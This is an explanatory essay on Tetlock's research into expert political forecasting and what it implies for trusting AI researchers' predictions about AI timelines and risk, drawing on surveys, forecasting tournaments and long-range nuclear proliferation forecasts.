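# Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment and how far to trust AI researchers' predictions

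## What Tetlock's study measured and what it found

*Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports a study (EPJ) in which he spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from people who comment on politics and economics for a living, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Most people who have heard of the book know only a one-line summary, that the average expert did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

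Tetlock's study concerned politics and economics, but people now often cite it in arguments about AI. AI researchers predict when machines will match human abilities and how dangerous those machines will be. The argument is that if years of study did not help political experts predict events, years of building AI systems may not help AI researchers either. But this argument relies on a one-line summary of Tetlock's findings that is partly wrong.

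### The people and the questions

The forecasters were 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics as part of their work, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. They typically held a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience in their field, according to Jason Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a detailed reading of the book. Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the mid-1980s, and most of the answers were in by 2003. The main questions were about events one, three or five years away, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

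A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, experts predicted whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They also predicted whether a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Tetlock gave each expert questions from inside and outside their field, so each was a specialist on some questions and an educated outsider on others.

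Sources differ on the size of the data set. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361 forecasts, while Tetlock and Gardner's 2016 article *How to see the future and know it when you see it* gives 28,000. Dividing the larger number by three gives about 27,450, so the larger number almost certainly counts the probability on each outcome separately, and the smaller one counts questions answered. A few questions with two outcomes instead of three would account for the remaining difference.

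### How to score a probability

A 70% forecast can't simply be marked right or wrong, so a study like this needs a score that works on probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

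Some researchers add up the squared gaps for all the outcomes, including "it did not happen". On a yes-or-no question this doubles every score, so the 0.81 becomes 1.62 and the scale runs from 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a later study from Tetlock's group, uses this version, so its scores look worse than they are to readers who expect a scale from 0 to 1.

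Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating to sound bold worsens the score on average, and so does moving a forecast toward 50% to avoid criticism.

An overall score combines two skills that Tetlock reported separately, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should happen. Discrimination is how well a person gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have one skill without the other. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 governments will fall within the year.

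| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecaster | 20% for every government | Perfect | None | 0.16 |
| Careful analyst | 60% for 20 shaky governments (12 fall), 10% for the other 80 (8 fall) | Perfect | Some | 0.12 |
| Overconfident analyst | 90% and 0% for the same two groups | Poor | Same as the careful analyst | 0.146 |

The first forecaster knows only the base rate, meaning how often governments fall, and cannot tell which governments are more likely to fall. The third has the same knowledge as the second but loses most of the advantage through overconfidence.

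### Experts against chimps, students, outsiders and formulas

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the book's scores on a composite scale where higher is better and the average expert stands at zero. (Foxes and hedgehogs are two kinds of expert, explained below.)

| Source of the forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious trend extrapolation | 0.035 |
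| Aggressive trend extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Equal odds on every outcome (the "chimp") | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

Experts barely beat the chimp, a rule that puts 33% on each of three outcomes. They may still have known much more than nothing, because overconfidence can give a knowledgeable forecaster a score no better than the chimp's. For example, a forecaster might always put 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the other two. Summing the squared gaps over all three outcomes, where lower is better, this forecaster scores 0.06 for a hit and 1.46 for a miss, while the chimp always scores 0.67. The forecaster must pick the right outcome 57% of the time to tie with the chimp, though blind picking would be right only a third of the time.

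In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock called overconfidence the major finding of *Expert Political Judgment*. He said that when political experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Tetlock also gave questions to psychology students at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimp baseline. Press summaries saying that experts forecast "no better than the rest of us" are therefore wrong about the only people in the study who could count as ordinary.

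Comparing specialists with experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called dilettantes, is a better test of subject knowledge. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting a foreign region than someone with a doctorate in another field who regularly read serious newspapers. Both groups predicted too much change, according to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, and the specialists did so more than the dilettantes, which helps explain why they had so little advantage. They may have predicted more change because they knew more ways in which a country could fall apart.

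The formulas did better than any group of people. Trend extrapolation, which continues the recent trend in each case, beat the average expert in both its cautious and its aggressive form. The best formulas were autoregressive distributed lag models, regressions that predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. But forecasts that just matched the frequencies of the recent past, a cruder kind of base rate, scored below the experts and even below the chimp, so the results don't show that simple rules in general beat experts.

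### Foxes and hedgehogs

These averages hide large differences in accuracy between experts, which Tetlock tried to explain. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-right politics had no reliable effect on accuracy. Better-known experts forecast slightly worse.

Experts' style of thinking did matter to their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to describe hedgehogs, who confidently apply one big theory to most things, and foxes, who combine many partial ideas and doubt themselves. A free-market advocate and a socialist can both be hedgehogs, because the label describes how they think rather than their politics.

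Foxes scored 0.015, above the chimp, and hedgehogs scored −0.025, below it. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs was large compared with the other differences Tetlock found among his experts, but smaller than the gap between foxes and the best statistical models.

Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own field, which looked up to five years ahead, were notably weak. He offers two explanations, that a rigid view loses accuracy the further ahead a person projects it, and that hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more. The overall result that expertise added little is therefore an average over people it helped and people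 it hurt. Anyone applying that result to another profession would need to know how many of its members are foxes.

Part of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs lies in how they responded to failed predictions. Tetlock compared how much they changed their minds with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. After a failed prediction, foxes made 59% of the change the theorem called for and hedgehogs made 19%. When events proved them right, hedgehogs made 80% of the change and foxes made 60%.

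The foxes' advantage over hedgehogs largely disappeared in two cases. The first was when forecasts were averaged. Hedgehogs err in different directions, so their mistakes cancel, and Collins reports that the average of all hedgehog forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all fox forecasts. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The second was when Tetlock asked experts to split the question of Canada's break-up into many detailed scenarios. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1, and even after they adjusted the totals back to 1, their accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level.

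### The Good Judgment Project and the first superforecasters

A second, much larger test began in 2011. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a four-year tournament in which five university-based teams forecast the answers to nearly 500 questions about world affairs. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs.

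Mellers and colleagues looked for the fox effect in the first two years of data, covering 743 people and 199 questions. They measured it with a single item, which explained Berlin's hedgehog and fox and asked people to place themselves between the two on a five-point scale. Calling oneself a hedgehog had a correlation of 0.09 with a worse Brier score, which is in the same direction as EPJ's finding, but they did not count it as significant. Higher scores on a seven-item test of active open-mindedness, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own view, did correlate significantly with better accuracy, at 0.10. The difference between the two results matters little, because either correlation corresponds to about 1% of the variation in accuracy.

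The later project found only a weak effect. Tetlock and Gardner wrote in their 2016 article that open-minded people did "quite a bit better", but these correlations only weakly support that. They are also limited evidence against the original finding, because a single self-rating is a crude measure and the volunteers differed from career experts with theories to defend.

Popular accounts of Tetlock's work tend to omit that, in the same data, scores on two true-or-false tests of current affairs predicted accuracy about twice as well as open-mindedness did, with a correlation of roughly 0.2. Intelligence tests predicted accuracy about as well as the knowledge tests. Working in a team (0.30) and revising forecasts often (0.49) correlated more strongly with accuracy. Knowing about politics helped these well-read volunteers forecast it, but their knowledge was general rather than professionally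 specialised, so the result is compatible with EPJ's finding that a modest amount of knowledge brings most of the benefit.

The tournament also produced the first superforecasters. After the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% of their forecasters in five elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that for two years in a row the group did not slide back toward the average, which it should have done if luck had produced its first-year scores. The elite teams had company and motivation that other volunteers lacked, so their success reflects both selection and good working conditions. Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), say that the whole project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. They also say it beat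 professional intelligence analysts, but others dispute that comparison.

Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on short-term questions. The vast majority of forecasts looked between a month and a year ahead. In a 2015 class published by Edge, Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days out as regular forecasters were 80 days out. He added that the tournament had no questions that looked much further ahead, and that on the five-year questions in his earlier work, hardly anyone had done appreciably better than random guessing.

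### Caplan's objection and Tetlock's correction

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the book may be the best ever written on political psychology, but he also thinks Tetlock underrates experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), he argues that Tetlock's questions are "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps".

The questions are too hard for experts because Tetlock left out what experts would have found obvious. Caplan's earlier post *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) points to the book's methodological appendix, which describes a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test that questions had to pass. This excluded matters on which a field firmly agrees, where experts are most reliable. The questions are too easy for chimps because Tetlock had already divided the future into sensible options. No option offered growth of a million percent, for example, so random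 guessing scored better than it would have if absurd options had been included.

Caplan is right that the comparison with the chimp, meaning random guessing, depends heavily on who writes the options and how many easy questions are included. A different list could have let the experts win comfortably. His point also applies to the comparison with outsiders, since specialists would do better on questions that are obvious to them but not to outsiders. It applies much less to trend extrapolation, because the formulas did better than the experts on the same questions with the same options. Collins, who accepts Caplan's other points, thinks extrapolation is the right benchmark. The experts still have one excuse for losing to the formulas, because they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake and probably gave many answers without much thought.

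Tetlock has spent years trying to take back the chimp joke. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily on questions one year out, and their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years. Michael Gove, a leader of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book as grounds for doubting the experts who warned against leaving. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that this was a "somewhat dangerous misreading". He said the experts might turn out to be wrong, but ignoring them completely was dangerous.

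Tetlock and colleagues made their most explicit correction in 2023, writing that reviewers eager to expose false expertise had often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. EPJ did find that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But it did not find that their forecasts were no better than a chimp's. It also did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". Tetlock and colleagues made the correction when reporting on a small set of 25-year forecasts, mostly left out of the original analysis, on which specialists in nuclear proliferation did beat generalists.

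EPJ therefore supports a fairly narrow claim. On contested political and economic questions, with a few fixed options and answers due within five years, specialists forecast on average about as well as educated professionals from other fields. They did slightly better than assigning equal odds to every option, far better than undergraduates, and worse than a formula that continued the current trend. Specialists who held their theories loosely did better than those who held them tightly. The study cannot settle whether people with a proven forecasting record do better than specialists, because no such people took part. For that reason, a researcher who co-wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a later review of the evidence on that question, judged EPJ unsuitable for answering it.

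## The case for discounting AI researchers' predictions

*Expert Political Judgment* found that specialists forecast about as well as educated people from other fields. People who extend this result to AI attribute it to the kind of question the specialists faced, and think AI researchers face a harder version. The main AI question is when machines will match people at all or most work. No such machine has ever existed, so researchers have no earlier case to learn from. The answer may also be decades away, so they rarely find out whether a prediction was good in time to learn from it. Researchers also have a stake in the answer, since a date twenty years off makes their work look important and is too distant to embarrass them if it proves wrong. If all this is right, skill at building AI systems is weak evidence of skill at predicting when they will reach a given level of ability.

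Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made an early version of this argument in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, writing that predicting when AI will arrive is a task "simply not suited for good expert performance". Psychologists had already listed the conditions under which experts judge well, such as repeated tasks, quick feedback and problems that split into parts. Armstrong and Sotala found that AI forecasters clearly had only one of these conditions in their favour, that people expect and tolerate errors. They cited Tetlock's book for a narrower point, that experts deserve more trust if they hold their theories less rigidly and stay closer to the evidence.

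More recent versions of this argument also stress the lack of feedback. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in a report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Katja Grace, who runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025 that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

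People who make this argument often overlook two limits. First, experts predict well in some fields. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) points out that chemists can predict how a reaction will turn out. AI Impacts thought AI looked like one of the harder subjects to predict, but it had not investigated how badly experts do in such subjects. Second, outsiders face the same lack of precedent and the same long wait to find out whether a prediction was right. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge this, adding that "we have no reason to trust the non-expert's opinion in the first place".

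### The 95 predictions and the spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the argument on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. Predictions were often fifty years apart. About a third of those labelled "expert" put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did a slightly larger share of those labelled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, which would have been the closest equivalent in AI to EPJ's result.

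But the comparison rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, and counted everything marked "expert authority" as an expert's prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala confirmed the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016).

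Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and the groups no longer looked alike. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, and the differences don't show which group was closer to the truth.

The wide disagreement is still good evidence that most individual predictions are far off, though some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "human-level AI". AI Impacts quotes one researcher who took it to mean a machine that processes information on human principles, and another who preferred to ask when machines could do 80% of human jobs. The median of scattered predictions can still be useful, just as the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts in Tetlock's study was more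 accurate than nearly every individual hedgehog's.

Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 looked much like the rest, and they suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. But only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012, so the failures were bound to be predictions that were too early. Public statements probably lean toward early dates anyway, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and short-term predictions are more likely to be published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s seem to have expected human-level AI only after 2014.

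### What published researchers said in the surveys

Inviting every researcher in a defined group to take a survey avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts has run four such surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in a leading journal. The table shows the median year by which respondents in the first three surveys gave each of two outcomes a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation |
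|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The low response rates are less worrying than they look. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had little reason to respond more often than others. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it.

The gap between the two columns of dates is more troubling. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them in every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2016 it was 77 years later. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would adopt them. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can also move the median by ten to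 fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

Answers this unstable suggest that many respondents had no settled view. Scott Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many of them worked on topics like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in these terms. In the 2023 survey, only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The single curve that usually represents the respondents' collective view also depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a distribution to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the distributions.

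The median date for "every task" barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward 13 years in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts also drew respondents from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so a different mix of respondents could explain part of it.

In 2023, Alexander used a list of 32 milestones to check the surveys' nearer-term predictions. The 2016 group did well, with six milestones coming earlier than its median dates and six coming later. It also correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would write high school history essays. The 2022 group did badly. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected, eight of them outside its 90% range, and none came later. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent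 in 2022 expected this in 2027.

Alexander's explanation is that respondents partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later. If someone always says "about six years", how accurate they look depends on whether the event happens to take six years or three months.

### The 2054 miss

The December 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer from more than 1,000 published AI researchers was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

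A median of 2054 means that respondents thought the event about as likely to come before 2054 as after, so 2026 was still possible. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see an event arrive very early, and one surprise would prove little. But this one came after eight milestones had arrived earlier than the 90% range, which is hard to put down to bad luck.

The miss supports the claim that AI researchers are poor at predicting when AI will progress, but it gives much less support to the idea that other people are better. Todd, who follows AI closely but is not an AI researcher, gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that insight is much harder to predict than steady effort, citing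 the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem then unproved.

Experts also disagreed widely on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives figures from LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The bottom quartile of experts put the probability at 30% and the top quartile at 81%. The median alone would hide a group that was much less surprised by the events of 2026.

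The direction of the error also counts against the premise that researchers' stake in AI distorts their answers. Such a bias should mostly have led them to promise too much too soon. Many of the early public predictions did so, but the 2022 and 2024 respondents expected progress to be slower than it was.

### What to do with an unreliable forecast

Some people ignore the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question about human extinction, to which half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Wording can greatly change answers to questions about risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, mentions a study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". But the median answer was 5% or 10%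 for each of her three versions of the question, and 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject.

Surveys have uses besides prediction. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 researchers, which the team valued for showing what researchers worry about, not for its predictive power. Grace adds that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and that people who reject the researchers' guesses usually rely on someone else's without admitting it.

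Armstrong and Sotala concluded instead that people should greatly widen the range of dates they consider possible. Their conclusion fits the evidence better, but a wider range does not make AI more distant. Suppose a forecast follows a bell curve centred on 2050, with an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2040 and 2060. Doubling the width of the curve leaves the middle at 2050 but raises the chances of arrival before 2030 and after 2070 from 0.5% to 10% each, so a reader who had dismissed arrival before 2030 would now have to plan for it.

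If AI researchers' 5% risk estimate is unreliable, the right figure could be 0.5% or 30%. Someone who discards the estimate falls back on their earlier belief, which needs its own defence. *Expert Political Judgment* gives no reason to think the risk is below 5%.

A third approach is to give more weight to people with good track records. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this, along with favouring people who make clear predictions that others can check. Nobody has a record on human-level AI, but many people now have records on shorter-term questions about test scores, AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. These records are short, and someone could do well on them just by having expected fast progress during a period when progress was fast.

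Deferring to superforecasters takes this idea further, but their records come mostly from political questions with answers due within a year. Some evidence suggests that good forecasters also find AI harder to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a prediction site that gives more weight to users who have been right before. The site's forecasts beat a simple base-rate formula on AI questions, but by about 30% less than on questions in general. However, there were only 56 AI questions, and they may simply have been harder. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

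That leaves base rates, which are hard to apply to something that has never happened. The formula in the Metaculus comparison, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance of a first success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the attempt to build human-level AI began in 1956, when the field got its name, the chance of success in the ten years after 2026 is 12%. If it began in 2012, when large neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, the chance is 40%. The result depends mostly on the starting date, and choosing it well takes some knowledge of AI.

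EPJ supports extrapolating the current trend more than using crude base rates. For AI, extrapolation would have predicted faster progress than many people expected. The faster trend that began in 2024 continued, and Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he placed them halfway between that trend and a return to the older, slower one.

### Calling people hedgehogs

Readers of Tetlock can also discount individuals by calling them hedgehogs. Kurzweil is easy to label this way because he fits biological evolution, technology and computing into a single law of accelerating change. But he also combines several methods of prediction and makes checkable forecasts about intermediate steps, which Armstrong and Sotala count as useful evidence about a predictor. Readers could therefore cite his published work to call him either a hedgehog or a fox.

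The hedgehog label fits people on both sides of the debate equally well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A sceptic could describe Schmidt as a hedgehog who thinks bigger models will solve everything, and an enthusiast could describe Marcus as one who thinks such models will always reach a limit. Schmidt turned out to be right, but this doesn't show that he is a fox, because a hedgehog also predicts correctly when his one big theory is right.

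Tetlock classified his experts as foxes or hedgehogs using a questionnaire about how they think, not by reading their opinions, and then compared the groups' average accuracy. The groups' scores overlap too much to predict any one person's accuracy from the label, and in the later tournament a single self-rating as fox or hedgehog predicted almost nothing about accuracy. A label from an opponent in a public argument is even worse evidence, because the opponent has a reason to choose the unflattering word and short public statements leave out most of a person's doubts.

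How people revise their forecasts is easier to check. After a failed prediction, Tetlock's foxes changed their minds far more than his hedgehogs did. Todd published his expectations in March 2025 and later reviewed them, finding about three on track and three or four too slow. He says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of that year and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

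## The case for giving AI researchers' knowledge more weight

Tetlock's experts predicted elections, coups and wars, where one person's decision or a few thousand votes can change the outcome. Much of AI progress is steadier. Developers train models with more computing power each year, and scores on standard tests rise along measurable trends. Forecasters also often learn within months whether they were right. Researchers can use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it. Political scientists have no comparably precise formula for predicting when a government will fall. On this view, EPJ tested experts on a subject where knowledge helps unusually little, so its results may not apply to AI.

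AI researchers' knowledge may help them choose which trends to extrapolate and judge how long those trends will last. Scores on a test stop rising as they near 100%, for example, and computing power grows only while companies can pay for it. People who discount researchers can reply that steady trends help outsiders just as much, since anyone can extend a line on a chart and trend extrapolation beat Tetlock's experts. But Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run a research consultancy, suggest in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, with only 40% confidence, that expertise may help in machine learning because people need to understand scaling laws to predict with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in the XPT, a 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities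 than superforecasters to the test scores that AI went on to reach, though both groups underestimated AI's progress.

### Which AI questions let experts learn

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' judgment fails, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting experts. The situation must contain regular signs of what is coming, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

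Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment is real but develops only under certain conditions. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They could learn to do this because the infection has early signs and they had seen many sick babies. A share trader has no such signs to learn from, because the share price already reflects any public information that could be used to predict it.

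Kahneman and Klein think Tetlock's experts did badly because long-term political forecasting is close to impossible for anyone. If so, EPJ's result applies only to subjects that are equally unpredictable. But they overstate Tetlock's finding when they write that the experts were no better than "untrained readers of newspapers", because the outsiders who did as well as the experts had doctorates.

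Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" points out that a professional can be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. AI researchers may likewise deserve trust on some questions about AI and not on others.

| Question | Regular patterns to learn from | When forecasters find out |
|---|---|---|
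| Next year's best score on an existing test | Usually, until scores near the maximum | Within a year |
| How long a task AI can complete next year | Yes, a measured trend | Within a year |
| When human-level AI will arrive | Partly, since computing power follows a trend but nobody knows how much is enough | Once, perhaps decades later |
| Whether AI will cause human extinction | No past cases | Never in time to learn from it |

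Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 round of LEAP that asked the same people to predict both AGI dates and near-term progress in the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored one-year predictions from a survey.

Yearly feedback is still slow compared with what a nurse gets, and researchers don't always use it. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. Kahneman also warns that when professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but little on long-term ones, their short-term success makes them overconfident about the long term. An AI researcher who predicts next year's test scores well may feel just as sure about 2040, with much less reason.

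The two conditions apply to intuition, but a forecast can also rest on a calculation. Kahneman and Klein accept that formulas can find weak patterns that people miss. A researcher who publishes a calculation of when AI will reach some level needs less personal practice than one who offers a hunch, because others can check the steps. However, such calculations usually contain hunches too, such as a guess at how much computing power human-level AI would need.

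### Nuclear forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock has some evidence on whether specialist knowledge helps with predictions over decades. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadlines passed in 2022.

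Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or, for the 1997 group, had written about them. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

The proliferation specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists. The effect size, *d*, was 0.40, meaning the average gap between the groups was 0.4 times its standard deviation across 126 combinations of country and period. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

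Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that made their field important. Critics often accuse AI safety researchers of this. But when proliferation specialists put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists also put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while generalists put it at 18%. These results show that people who study a danger for a living don't necessarily overstate it, though AI researchers still might.

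Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference between the two subjects is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while border changes depend on politics. Predicting how much computing power AI developers will have in three years is closer to the engineering side. Predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe also requires predicting how governments, companies and future AI systems will behave, and no established science covers that. But nuclear proliferation also depends partly on politics, because governments have to decide whether they want a bomb. In 1997, one specialist correctly singled out South Asia and North Korea, arguing that sanctions were "no match for nationalist passions" there.

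Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from "so wobbly an evidentiary base". The long-range questions were an afterthought, forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and they answered zero 65% of the time because the scale had steps of 10%. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Specialists did better even when the analysis counted only the actual cases of proliferation, which suggests that their advantage did not come only from ruling out unlikely countries such as Sweden.

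The stronger objection to applying this result to AI is that Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects during a calm period, whereas AI is changing quickly. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' forecasts of it would have scored 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73 (higher is worse), because the specialists had thought war less likely. So expertise that works in normal times can make people worse at anticipating a shock.

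### Did amateurs beat the intelligence analysts?

The best-known evidence that outsiders beat experts comes from the IARPA tournament. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. People who repeat this claim usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's programme manager for the tournament, and colleagues. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15 and the analysts scored 0.23, which made the method 34.7% more accurate.

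But the study combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The analysts traded in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, one of two crowdsourcing platforms that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2010 and 2020, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022). In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. Prices are more accurate when many people trade, and this market was small because only people with access to classified systems could join.

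The Good Judgment Project asked volunteers for probabilities and combined the most recent ones with an algorithm. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying their odds gives 49 to 9, so someone with both pieces of evidence should say 84%, but the average of their forecasts is 70%. If the event happens, moving the average to 84% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.02.

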